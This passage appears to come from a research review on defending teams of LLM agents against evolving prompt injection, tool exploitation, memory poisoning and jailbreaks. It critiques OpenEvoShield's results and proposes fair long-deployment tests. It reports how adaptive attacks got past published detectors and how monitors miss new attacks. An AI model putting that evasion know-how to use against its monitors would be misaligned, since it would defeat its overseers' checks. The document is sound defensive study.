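On the ten months of data, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response, and 81.5% of all attempts, at a false positive rate of 1%. The self-trained detector caught nearly all attempts at the same false positive rate. But active monitoring did better than the self-trained detector on two automated attacks that were absent from the data.

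| Attack | Self-trained detector | Active monitoring | Active monitoring, successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 9% | 40% | 51% |
| GCG | 12% | 59% | 79% |

Most of the remaining misses occurred because nonsensical text in these attacks confused the step that separates the request from its surroundings. Some false alarms came from prompts with a plainly harmful request that the small model answered without any jailbreak. Others came from harmless prompts with words such as "wound" or "abuse", which set off the moderation tool. Unfamiliar wording alone wouldn't cause a false alarm, so a Zulu question about an invoice should pass.

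Nobody seems to have built an equivalent for teams of agents, but the idea could apply to them too. An operator could show a suspicious message to fresh copies of the honest agents in an isolated environment, then ask them questions with known answers. If the message makes them answer many unrelated questions wrongly, it is probably an attack, even if its wording is new. Their answers should not change if the message just introduces a new report format.

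This approach would be better at catching instructions that work on any request than arguments about one question. Piet and colleagues' monitor misses jailbreaks written for a single request, because they stop working when the request changes. A test on unrelated questions would also miss A3's argument for answer D, or a false memory entry about one supplier. To catch these, the operator would have to test the agents on the subject of the message and know the correct answer.

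### Acting on an "unknown" verdict

In the five-agent case, OpenEvoShield quarantined A3 and A4, although A4 was honest, and the other three agents answered B. Quarantine stops an attack quickly, but it handles doubtful cases the same way as proven ones. As with INFA-GUARD's replacements, a false alarm can deprive the team of its only agent with a particular tool.

G-Safeguard cuts only a flagged agent's outgoing messages, so the agent can keep working while someone investigates, but the other agents don't receive its results. An operator could instead hold back only actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or writing to shared memory. That would make a false alarm less disruptive, but a persuasive message could still reach the other agents.

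Yan and colleagues tested PropGuard, an alternative to cutting agents off. A language model classifies each suspicious step in the conversation as harmful or merely unusual. For harmful steps, it identifies the cause as a message, a tool, a memory entry or the agent itself. The system then traces the harm to its source, repairs the source (for example, by cleaning the memory entry or calling the tool again), and reruns the later steps that depended on it. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed successfully.

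| Attack | Pruning | Repair and rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tool exploitation | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Memory poisoning | 85.0% | 93.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per attack, so the differences are only four to six tasks each, though repair did better in all three cases. Removing the step that separates harmful from merely suspicious also lowered all three results, to 75.0%, 86.7% and 88.3%. That step matters most after an "unknown" verdict. But the attacks were familiar kinds, and a new attack may fool a language model that has to judge it, as it fooled the agents.

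Repair also can't undo an email that an agent has already sent. A person has to decide whether to allow actions like that before the agent takes them, and human attention is limited. At the detection rates in the first section's example, a reviewer would examine about 54 alarms to find six attacks. A test of effects could put the most suspicious alarms first.

### Learning from verdicts that may be wrong

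Treating every unfamiliar case as an attack would also contaminate the next update's training data with false alarms. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the system trained only on jailbreaks it had correctly flagged, so the 33 or so false alarms never entered the training data. But the paper describes no step that would keep them out in live use.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and AdaptiveGuard's error rates stay the same. Out of 100,000 prompts, the system would flag about 95 jailbreaks and 3,500 harmless prompts. If it then trained on all of them as attacks, 97% of the new examples would be mislabelled. The next version would be more likely to block similar harmless prompts, which would add more mislabelled examples to its training data.

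The opposite mistake, clearing a new attack as a harmless change, is just as persistent. If a reviewer or an automatic rule makes this mistake, the normal boundary shifts towards the attack, the classifiers learn to pass it, and an adaptive threshold becomes looser.

An operator can limit both errors by keeping "unknown" cases out of all updates until someone has resolved them. Piet and colleagues suggest something similar for active monitoring, whose false positive rate they consider too high for automatic retraining. Analysts would check what it finds and add confirmed jailbreaks to the detector's training set. In OpenEvoShield, a confirmed attack would also need its own class, or the system could keep labelling it unknown based on its energy score. Zhang and colleagues don't describe how the system would add one.

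Because review takes time, a harmless new tool keeps causing alarms until someone reviews it, and a backlog of such cases could hide a real attack. Reviewers should also check some conversations that raised no alarm. If they look only at alarms, they will find false alarms but not missed attacks, and the detector's training data will lack the most useful examples.

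## How well does a combined defence hold up over 100 deployment rounds?

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenEvoShield's four parts together in a simulated deployment of 100 rounds, in which both the attacks and the honest agents' behaviour changed. No other published experiment seems to have tested a team of LLM agents under both changes for so long. OpenEvoShield had the lowest attack success rate in every phase. However, some of the figures for rival defences come from a different experiment, some of the supposedly new attacks resemble earlier ones, and several results conflict with one another.

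### The three phases

In rounds 1 to 30, neither the attacks nor the honest agents change. In rounds 31 to 70, a new attack variant arrives every five rounds, eight in all, while the embeddings of the honest agents' messages shift. In rounds 71 to 100, the attacks come from four held-out categories and the honest agents keep changing. The agents run on a Gemini model, by default in randomly connected teams.

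The held-out categories are:

- prompt injections that share no vocabulary with the trigger phrases in the training data
- tool attacks that exploit features absent from the training data
- memory attacks that crowd out genuine entries with large amounts of misleading text
- attacks designed for teams that write code, adapted to question answering and tool use.

The paper gives much less detail about benign drift. It doesn't explain how the researchers shifted the honest agents' embeddings or by how much, except at round 55, when the agents receive two new tools. New attacks and benign drift always occur in the same phases, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

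Zhang and colleagues compare OpenEvoShield with seven other defences. AgentSafe restricts which messages agents may send and which memories they may read. Challenger prompts agents to question one another's answers, and Inspector adds a reviewing agent. G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and INFA-GUARD are the graph detectors described earlier. These six train only on first-phase data. The seventh is a version of INFA-GUARD that trains throughout, with an elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty and a single learning speed. Zhang and colleagues cite BlindGuard, which Miao and colleagues designed for unfamiliar attacks, but do not include it in the comparison.

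### Results by phase

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for prompt injection on CSQA after three message rounds. The last column gives the novel detection rate for the held-out attacks.

| Defence | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 | Novel detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 65.3% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| AgentSafe | 55.6% | 68.5% | 76.2% | 6.5% |
| Challenger | 45.9% | 62.3% | 71.8% | 5.8% |
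| Inspector | 26.9% | 47.5% | 60.8% | 7.2% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 3.5% |
| GUARDIAN | 26.2% | 44.5% | 58.3% | 4.8% |
| INFA-GUARD | 23.3% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| INFA-GUARD with EWC | 22.5% | 29.8% | 40.5% | 19.3% |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1% | 24.5% | 28.5% | 61.8% |

The other two kinds of attack show the same pattern. In the last phase, OpenEvoShield's ASR was 8.5% for tool attacks and 13.0% for memory attacks, compared with 20.8% and 24.5% for INFA-GUARD with EWC, and 35.8% and 42.3% for ordinary INFA-GUARD. The paper's summary mentions five benchmarks over 100 rounds, but the results by phase cover only three of them, leaving out MMLU and GSM8K.

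Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in INFA-GUARD's ASR from 23.3% to 45.8% to a detector that had overfitted to the first phase's attacks. But ASR rose by more (23.8 percentage points) in the team without a defence, which has no detector to become outdated, so the later attacks were evidently harder to resist even without that problem.

Comparing each defence with the undefended team in the same phase is fairer. In the middle phase, INFA-GUARD reduced ASR by 30%, INFA-GUARD with EWC by 54% and OpenEvoShield by 62%. In the last phase, the reductions were 15%, 45% and 61%. As the attacks changed, OpenEvoShield's reduction stayed almost the same, while that of INFA-GUARD, which never updated, halved.

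OpenEvoShield's false positive rate (FPR) rose slightly, from 3.5% in the first phase to 4.2% and then 4.8%. GUARDIAN's rose from 6.4% to 9.2%. That is a small increase for a detector that supposedly didn't adapt to 70 rounds of benign drift in this comparison. Either GUARDIAN is robust to such drift or the simulated drift was mild.

How the agents were connected made little difference. In the last phase, OpenEvoShield's defence success rate (MDSR) ranged from 80.5% in a chain to 85.3% in a star, and its false positive rate (FPR) stayed between 4.5% and 5.1%.

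### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed or simplified parts of the defence one at a time to see which ones matter. The ASR figures here differ from those in the previous table, and the paper doesn't state which attacks they cover.

| Version | ASR, middle phase | ASR, last phase | MDSR, last phase | Novel detection rate | FPR, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 13.1% | 15.8% | 83.5% | 61.8% | 4.8% |
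| No rate controller | 21.5% | 28.3% | 71.0% | 49.2% | 9.8% |
| Same learning speed on both sides | 18.2% | 22.7% | 77.2% | 55.3% | 8.5% |
| No normal-boundary updater | 19.7% | 25.1% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 14.5% |
| No attack-side updater | 26.5% | 35.2% | 63.2% | 35.8% | 10.2% |
| No EWC penalty | 19.3% | 27.8% | 72.0% | 48.5% | 11.8% |
| Classifiers vote, no open-world detector | 18.2% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
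| No energy score | 13.8% | 22.5% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Scores for single agents only | 16.8% | 20.3% | 79.0% | 55.2% | 7.2% |

Retraining the attack classifiers matters most. Without it, ASR in the last phase rises from 15.8% to 35.2%. Retraining without the EWC penalty lowers it only to 27.8%, so the penalty accounts for much of the benefit.

The normal-boundary updater has the largest effect on false alarms, which triple without it. GUARDIAN has no such updater, yet its false-positive rate (9.2%) was lower than that of OpenEvoShield without one (14.5%), so the updater may partly be correcting a problem that the rest of OpenEvoShield creates.

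Learning at different speeds also seems to help. With equal speeds, ASR in the last phase is 6.9 points higher and FPR nearly doubles. Removing the rate controller altogether does more harm, raising ASR to 28.3%. INFA-GUARD with EWC, a much simpler system that keeps training, averaged 28.6% over the three kinds of attack. If the table uses a similar average, OpenEvoShield without its rate controller is hardly better.

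The energy score has almost no effect on ASR in the middle phase but lowers it by 6.7 points in the last phase. This fits the score's purpose of recognising unfamiliar categories, and is one of the more convincing details in the results.

The parts depend on one another, so these differences don't add up to the total benefit. For example, an outdated boundary of normal behaviour distorts the scores that the open-world detector uses, so removing the boundary updater causes more false alarms and worsens the detection of new attacks.

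The researchers also varied four settings: the ratio between the two learning speeds, the number of classifiers, the strength of the EWC penalty and the number of past rounds the rate controller uses. On CSQA in the middle phase, MDSR was 81.2% with a history of 5 rounds, 87.5% with 20 and 84.1% with 50. It stayed between 79.5% and 87.9% across all the settings and attack types they tried, so the defence doesn't depend on one exact choice of settings.

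However, the paper reports these tests on the middle phase and says the default values were "therefore" adopted. Choosing the settings on the same rounds used to compare OpenEvoShield with its rivals would favour OpenEvoShield. The paper doesn't describe similar tuning for the rivals.

### Baselines from another experiment

For their single-phase comparison, Zhang and colleagues took the results for AgentSafe, Challenger, Inspector, G-Safeguard and INFA-GUARD from Zhou and colleagues, who developed INFA-GUARD. Exactly the same figures appear as the results for rounds 1 to 30 of the 100-round experiment, so those figures don't seem to have been measured in that experiment.

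Zhou and colleagues also measured these figures with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, whereas OpenEvoShield's agents ran on Gemini. When Zhou and colleagues switched their agents to Qwen3-235B, INFA-GUARD's ASR on CSQA fell from 23.3% to 13.4%. That drop of almost 10 points is three times OpenEvoShield's lead over INFA-GUARD in the first phase.

The undefended teams differed even more on CSQA, where their ASR was 59.3% with GPT-4o-mini and 41.5% with Gemini. INFA-GUARD reduced ASR by 61% relative to its undefended team, while OpenEvoShield reduced it by 52%. The published figures don't show that OpenEvoShield is better than INFA-GUARD when attacks and normal behaviour stay the same.

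Mixing the two experiments also explains why AgentSafe and Challenger appear to do worse than no defence in the first phase, with ASRs of 55.6% and 45.9% against 41.5%. Both did better than no defence in the original experiment, where the undefended team's ASR was 59.3%.

The later phases contain similar oddities that this doesn't explain, assuming all their results come from Gemini. AgentSafe is still worse than no defence on CSQA, and both Challenger and Inspector are worse than no defence against tool attacks. The AgentSafe result is believable because Yan and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini throughout, also found it slightly worse than no defence on CSQA in randomly connected teams, with an ASR of 45.3% against 44.7%. But in their test, Challenger and Inspector lowered the ASR of tool attacks from 48.3% to 35.0% and 13.3% respectively.

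The most useful comparison is probably with INFA-GUARD plus EWC in the last two phases. Zhang and colleagues built that baseline themselves, and it adapts throughout, as OpenEvoShield does. OpenEvoShield's lead over it on CSQA grows from 5.3 points in the middle phase to 12.0 in the last.

### Were the held-out attacks new?

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as new only if both its method and its wording differ from everything in the first two phases. If only one differs, they treat the attack as a variant of a known one. They also removed exact duplicates and checked that the embedding of each new attack was far from its nearest neighbour in the training data.

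The new prompt injections don't seem to meet the rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced 200 trigger phrases by paraphrasing known injections, and people checked that the phrases kept their hostile intent. Paraphrasing changes the wording, but the attacker still uses the same method.

Two other categories resemble attacks from the middle phase. In the case at round 45, the attacker uses an undocumented tool feature, and in the case at round 55, the attacker floods the shared memory. The paper describes its held-out tool and memory attacks this way, but its instructions for ordinary tool and memory attackers also describe these methods. If the cases come from the main experiment, OpenEvoShield had trained on both methods before the last phase began.

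The detection rates are consistent with this. OpenEvoShield detected 71.5% of the held-out memory attacks, its best result, and 52.2% of the attacks adapted from code-writing teams, its worst. Zhang and colleagues explain the gap differently, saying that flooding leaves a distinctive pattern over time, while the adapted attacks resemble normal reasoning. Both explanations could be true. For an operator facing a completely new attack method, 52.2% may be a better guide than the average of 61.8%.

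It is also unclear how long the held-out attacks stayed new to OpenEvoShield. The paper says the system adapted throughout the experiment, and its attack-side updater trains on true labels, so a held-out attack would enter the training data after one labelled round. But Zhang and colleagues write that they kept all four categories out of training, which would mean suspending some updates in the last phase. The paper doesn't say which they did.

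### What the novel detection rate counts

Without the energy score, OpenEvoShield's novel detection rate was zero, yet its ASR was only 22.5% and the team withstood the attack in 77.8% of tasks. If it had missed every held-out attack, as a rate of zero literally means, its ASR should have been close to that of the undefended team, which averaged 60.8% over the three kinds of attack in the last phase.

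Without the energy score, the system has no "unknown" label, so a measure that counts only that label must be zero. The system probably still stopped many new attacks but labelled them as known ones. An operator would care much more about whether the system stopped an attack than about how it labelled the attack.

This makes the comparison with the baselines hard to interpret. INFA-GUARD has no "unknown" label either, yet its rate is 3.1%, and the version with EWC has 19.3%. For these systems, the measure presumably counts any alarm. If so, the 61.8% and 19.3% figures measure different things. If the measure instead counts any alarm for every system, the zero is hard to reconcile with an ASR of 22.5%.

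ASR is therefore better evidence than the novel detection rate. OpenEvoShield's advantage in the last phase is smaller by this measure but still substantial, with an ASR of 28.5% on CSQA compared with 40.5% for INFA-GUARD with EWC.

### Results that conflict

According to the paper, each new variant in the middle phase lowered OpenEvoShield's MDSR by only 1.5 to 2.5 points, and the system recovered within five to eight rounds. But a new variant arrived every five rounds, so a recovery that took eight rounds still had three to go when the next variant arrived.

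The averages also suggest that the system did not fully recover after every dip. MDSR on CSQA fell from 91.2% in the first phase to 87.5% in the middle phase, a drop of 3.7 points, which is larger than any individual dip. Benign drift may account for some of the loss.

The detailed cases don't fit the schedule either. In them, variants arrive in rounds 45 and 55, so another should arrive in round 50. Yet the case that begins in round 45 shows full recovery and an ordinary learning speed in round 50. Perhaps the variants alternated between kinds of attack and the case followed only one, but the chart for CSQA alone reportedly shows all eight variants.

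The ASR and MDSR figures also conflict. For randomly connected teams on CSQA, one table gives OpenEvoShield an ASR of 20.1% and an MDSR of 79.9%. Another gives the same ASR but an MDSR of 91.2%. The results for the complete system show the same 91.2% MDSR but an ASR of 9.8%. Some of these figures may cover different sets of attacks, but the paper doesn't say so.

Two of OpenEvoShield's middle-phase results seem arithmetically incompatible. Its ASR for tool attacks was 6.5%, and its MDSR at the default settings was about 86%, so the team failed in about 14% of cases. A team fails a tool attack only when no majority of its agents resists, so at least half of the agents must have been compromised in each of those cases. That alone would make ASR at least 7%, or 8.4% in teams of five. Both figures can be right only if they cover different agents or different tasks.

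INFA-GUARD's results have a similar problem. In the text, its MDSR on CSQA falls from 92.5% to 51.8% during the middle phase, but in the single-phase table it is only 76.7%, before any attack has changed. Starting at 92.5% would also put INFA-GUARD slightly above OpenEvoShield's average for the first phase.

These conflicts make it risky to rely on any single figure, though they don't prove that the main result is wrong. Some could be copying errors or differences in what the researchers averaged, but only the original data could resolve them.

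### How much could be due to chance?

Zhang and colleagues give no error bars in their tables and don't state how often they repeated the experiment. The checklist attached to their paper isn't reliable evidence about how they ran their tests, because it describes PropGuard, a different system from an overlapping group of researchers, and probably belongs to the PropGuard paper. That checklist mentions "single-run results" without confidence intervals and says the code isn't public.

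Repeating the experiment would have been feasible. One run of 100 rounds takes about 18 hours on four graphics processors, so five runs would take less than four days.

The results are also uncertain because the held-out tool attacks come from only 50 templates. If each template counts as one independent test, a detection rate of about 62% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 61.8% and 3.1%, but it could explain some of the smaller differences between versions of OpenEvoShield, such as 61.8% against 55.3% when both sides learn at the same speed.

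The results also say nothing about attackers who know how the defence works. The attacks follow a fixed schedule, whichever ones OpenEvoShield blocks.

### Replications and rival systems

Zhang and colleagues posted the paper in June 2026, and a second posting has the same main results. They say they are releasing the defence code but withholding the attack templates. The code does not seem to be public yet, and no one seems to have independently replicated the results.

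Nobody seems to have tested a rival defence in a multi-agent system where attacks evolve and normal behaviour also drifts. Three systems published between August and October 2026 address parts of the problem, and their tests are stronger in some respects.

*GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) deals with forgetting by never overwriting an old detector. It represents an agent's work as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as retrieving a document or calling a tool. For each new task, it trains a new detector and freezes a copy. It sends each case to the detector whose training graphs were most similar in size and in the kinds of operation they contained. The method requires labelled data for every task, and storage grows with the number of tasks, although three detectors take up only 7.7 megabytes.

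Song and colleagues trained GRAD on three datasets in sequence, in two orders and with five random starting points. Its final accuracy over all three was 77.9%, compared with 56.4% for ordinary retraining and 64.8% for retraining with a sample of old data. The 95% confidence interval for GRAD's gain over retraining with old data was 9.1 to 19.1 points, so the advantage is unlikely to be chance.

On attack families absent from training, GRAD's accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 39.2% for the simpler method of retraining with old data. The ranking reversed when the researchers gave every family equal weight, so that large families no longer dominated. GRAD then scored 47.5% and retraining scored 53.5%. Neither method is much use at that level, since guessing would be right half the time if attacks and harmless cases were equally common.

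GRAD also rechecks another of its results on fresh data. Its basic detector had scored 5.3 points of AUC higher than a simpler one that reads operations in order, but on 47 newly generated sets of cases it did 6 points worse. OpenEvoShield's results have not been rechecked on fresh data.

GRAD's test includes task changes, which alter harmless behaviour along with the attacks, but it doesn't measure the effect of benign drift separately. In a small live test, GRAD lowered ASR from 35% to zero for agents running on one model and from 30% to 10% on another. However, false alarms also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed, from 100% to 75% and from 90% to 40% respectively. Zhang and colleagues report how often OpenEvoShield flags honest agents, but not how much work those agents fail to finish as a result.

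In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who respond to the defence, which Zhang and colleagues did not. Their system protects single agents without retraining a model. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did anything harmful. If so, the system writes a general rule about what to check next time and adds it to a library. For later tasks, it retrieves the most relevant rules and puts them in the agent's instructions. The system needs no true labels, but it writes no rule when the judge misses a harmful action.

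The attackers repeatedly queried the defended agent and revised their prompts based on its answers. The table shows how often they succeeded with one automated attack method, X-Teaming. SafeHarbor, the best of the other defences here, retrieves safety rules from a store of known risks.

| Agent's model | No defence | SafeHarbor | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
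| GLM-5.2 | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The advantage over SafeHarbor is large for DeepSeek but only 1.6 and 3.4 points for the other two models. The attackers couldn't read the rules and learned about the defence only through the agent's answers. Le and colleagues have released their code, which makes their results easier to check than OpenEvoShield's. But they started every benchmark with an empty library, so the tests don't show what happens when rules accumulate over months and legitimate work changes.

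*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in live use at the security company Sangfor. It updates a small model that screens prompts and responses. Once staff confirm a new threat, the system generates about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, retrains the model, and tests it. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

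The harmless examples are important for avoiding false alarms. When the threat is a new harmful subject, such as help with illegal gambling, they are legitimate requests about the same subject, so the model can't learn to block everything about gambling.

To find new subjects, the system looks for conversations unlike its training data and groups similar ones. When a group contains at least 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new harm, benign drift or noise. Ming and colleagues thus rely on people to make the distinction that OpenEvoShield tries to make automatically. Even so, they write that missing subjects are discovered mainly through customers. An attack that appears fewer than 30 times wouldn't trigger a review, and in a team of agents a single poisoned memory entry might do lasting damage long before the attack reaches that threshold.

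## How should a defence be tested for a long deployment?

An operator who plans to run a detector for a year needs to know how many attacks it will miss, and how many honest agents it will flag, in the tenth month as well as the first. A test can show this only if the detector works under the same restrictions as in real use. It can't learn from the future, and it receives labels late or not at all. Each deployment round of such a test has four steps:

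1. The team works through its tasks, with an attacker active in some of them.
2. The detector gives its verdicts, and the testers record them.
3. The testers release only the labels that an operator would have by then.
4. The detector updates itself, and the testers try a copy of it on saved attacks from earlier rounds.

Recording a defence's verdicts on each round before it trains on that round's labels avoids the flaw in the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published, which trains first. For the same reason, testers should choose thresholds and learning speeds on early rounds and then leave them fixed.

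### Lessons from malware research

Researchers who study Android malware have dealt with time order in their tests for years. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) proposed three rules for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app. Within each test period, the harmful and harmless apps must date from the same time. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use, which they put at about 10%.

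TESSERACT tested its rules on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. When the training and test data were drawn at random from all three years, the malware classifiers Drebin and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When both were trained on 2014 and tested on the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Random mixing puts some members of nearly every malware family into the training data, whereas a deployed classifier has to deal with a continuing stream of families that didn't exist when it was trained.

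The second rule stops a classifier from scoring well just by recognising new programming features, which it can do if the harmless apps are newer than the malware. A test of agents could have the same flaw if it combined attacks recorded in spring with honest conversations recorded in autumn, after the agents had received a database tool. The detector could then learn to label conversations as honest because they contain table names.

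In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested such a shortcut by taking harmless apps from one group of app stores and malware from another. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.936, which fell to 0.076 when they swapped the stores in the test data. Attacked and honest agent conversations should therefore come from the same team, with the same model, tools and kinds of task.

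Chow and colleagues also found that even a fair split can give a misleading result by chance. They trained classifiers on one year and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years. The MalScan classifier beat Drebin in the last pair (0.83 to 0.80) but lost in the other three, and its average was much lower (0.56 to 0.72). They recommend averaging over several starting dates and reporting the spread. In a simulated deployment, testers can also vary the order in which new attacks and tools arrive.

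### Four arms

If a detector gets worse during a test in which attacks and honest behaviour both change, testers can't tell which change caused the decline. To find out, they can run four versions of the deployment, or *arms*: one with no change, one where only honest behaviour drifts, one where only attacks evolve, and one with both changes. Everything else, including the tasks and the timing of each change, should be the same. The three-phase experiment by Zhang and colleagues covers only the first and last arms.

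The earlier bell-curve example illustrates what each arm reveals. In it, drift raises honest agents' mean score from 0 to 0.5, and evolution lowers attackers' mean score from 3 to 2. The last column gives the results if the operator moves the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%.

| Arm | False alarms, fixed threshold | Missed attacks, fixed threshold | Missed attacks, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
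| No change | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Benign drift only | 13% | 9% | 20% |
| Attack evolution only | 5% | 36% | 36% |
| Both | 13% | 36% | 56% |

With a fixed threshold, drift affects only false alarms and evolution affects only missed attacks. Once the operator adjusts the threshold, drift alone raises the missed-attack rate by 11 percentage points and evolution alone raises it by 27. Together they raise it by 47 points, 9 more than the sum of their separate effects. Only a test with all four arms (neither change, drift alone, evolution alone, and both) can measure those extra 9 points.

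In a real team the effects will be harder to separate, because a graph detector scores an attacker partly by its neighbours. If missed attacks rise in the drift-only arm, the honest agents' new behaviour is hiding old attacks. The arm without change is also worth running, because an adaptive detector can get worse by training on its own mistakes even when attacks and normal behaviour stay the same.

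Testers need to compare each defence with two baselines. An undefended team shows whether the attacks themselves have become more effective, and a copy of the detector frozen at launch shows what the updates contribute. Testers can score several detectors on the same recorded conversations if the detectors only monitor messages. A defence that cuts messages or replaces agents changes what happens next, so each one needs its own live run.

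### Sudden and gradual change

Both drift and attacks can be sudden or slow, and Helm and colleagues' control charts showed how much the pace matters. Testers should therefore introduce the same total change once in a single round and once spread over perhaps 30 rounds. They should space changes irregularly and leave some quiet periods long enough to show whether the detector recovers fully.

Testing drift and evolution at both speeds increases the number of arms from four to nine: one without change, two with drift only, two with evolution only, and four that combine them. At the pace of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, five repeats of all nine arms would take about 34 days for one defence, which is slow but feasible for a research group.

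Testers should make real benign changes, such as giving agents a new tool, upgrading their model or assigning a new type of task, instead of shifting the embeddings numerically. They should also include honest behaviour that looks suspicious. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) did this in *DriftNet* for a detector that reads the records of single agents. The detector flagged 2.9% of the harmless records chosen to look like attacks, and none of the 218 records in which the agent had read a malicious instruction and refused to follow it. An average over all harmless records could have hidden a much worse result on these difficult cases.

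### Late and missing labels

Real labels take time to arrive, unlike those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped their dataset at the end of 2016 partly because antivirus programs' verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. A poisoned memory entry might also go unnoticed for weeks.

A delay in receiving labels can matter more than the learning method. If a new attack appears every five rounds and labels arrive ten rounds late, the detector always trains on attacks two variants old. A useful test would repeat the deployment with labels arriving immediately, after a short delay, after a long delay, and never. It should also include some wrong labels, especially attacks that a reviewer has marked as harmless.

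The number of labels matters too, because people have to produce them. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on the apps it had classified with the least confidence. The table gives Drebin's average F1 score over 24 months.

| Share of new apps labelled | Number of labels | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 |

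The first 709 labels, about 30 a month, produced more than half of the improvement. A test that labels everything therefore shows little about which detector makes the best use of few labels. Pendlebury and colleagues also tried setting uncertain apps aside without labelling them. The score was 0.717, but someone would have had to inspect 10,283 apps. Verdicts of "unknown" create the same kind of work, so testers should count that work against the defence.

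Choosing which cases to label depends on how well a detector's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested this with ten classifiers over 30 months, using 50 to 400 labels a month. At every labelling budget, the classifier with the highest F1 score was different from the one whose confidence did this best. On their main dataset, every classifier got worse over time despite monthly updates. The decline did not appear on two older datasets, which is another reason to test on more than one.

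### Old attacks that return

An attacker can go back to an old method at any time. Companies told Chow and colleagues that they still see malware circulating years after it first appeared. A detector that forgets old attacks as it learns new ones could still do well in a test that never repeats an attack.

Testers can measure forgetting by rerunning saved attacks from earlier rounds and taking the difference between the detector's best past result on each attack and its current one. They should run this check on a copy of the detector and then discard the copy, so that the check doesn't refresh the detector's memory. They can also stop using an attack after, for example, round 20 and bring it back in round 90 to see whether the whole team still withstands it. The returning attack should use the tools the team has by then, because a detector might recognise an old recording by its outdated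 tools.

### Attackers who react to the defence

The attacks so far have followed a schedule, but real attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

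Four of the 12 were separate detectors that screen text, the closest to the systems in this report. Attackers who could see the detector's score got past three of them more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. In a selection of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 human competition participants together succeeded in every case. These results assume plenty of computing power and many attempts, so they describe what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often an average attack succeeds.

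*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, found that most defences that stopped a fixed attack let a meaningful share of the new ones through. It also shows why a test needs an undefended comparison. Against one recent model, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so even a useless defence would have looked nearly perfect. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that did well on fixed attacks. But the adaptive attacks were tested on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, and the fixed ones on 420, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

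*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) found that embedding-based detectors did much worse when the attacker's messages resembled honest ones, and were sometimes worse than no defence. The signal they relied on also faded as honest agents repeated what the attacker had told them. Testers should therefore report results after each message round within a task, since a detector may have only a short time to act.

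Defences that restrict what an attacker can send may stay effective for longer than those that try to recognise attacks, because they may depend less on keeping a detector up to date. *AgentSys* (2026) describes a system that keeps untrusted text away from the main agent and lets only data in a fixed format through. Attackers who knew the design had limited success against it. However, the system's developers ran that test, with only one model, and the results of Nasr and colleagues are a good reason to wait for outsiders to test it before relying on the result.

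Testers have to state what the attacker knows, what feedback it receives and how many attempts it gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the attacker know the defence's rules, which is a sensible default because secrets leak. Testers should also plot attack success against the number of attempts, because the number of attempts made a large difference in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues.

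Attackers can also target an adaptive detector's updates and exploit the resulting weakness many rounds later. A long test should therefore let the attacker keep what it learns from one deployment round to the next, and credit it for attacks that succeed later. Apparently nobody has run such a test on a team of language-model agents.

The four arms use scheduled attacks so that comparing them shows why a detector gets worse. Attackers that react would choose different attacks against each defence and in each arm, so a comparison between arms would not isolate one change. Separate runs with reacting attackers show how badly the detector can fail.

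### How many alarms are right?

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false, as in the first section's example. If ten of 500 checks involve malicious agents, OpenEvoShield, with a detection rate of 61.8% and a false positive rate of 4.8%, would raise about six correct alarms and 24 false ones, so only about 21% of its alarms would be correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the checks involve malicious agents, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

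$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this formula with a detection rate of 61.8%.

| Malicious share of checks | Alarms that are right, FPR 4.8% | Alarms that are right, FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 76% | 99% |
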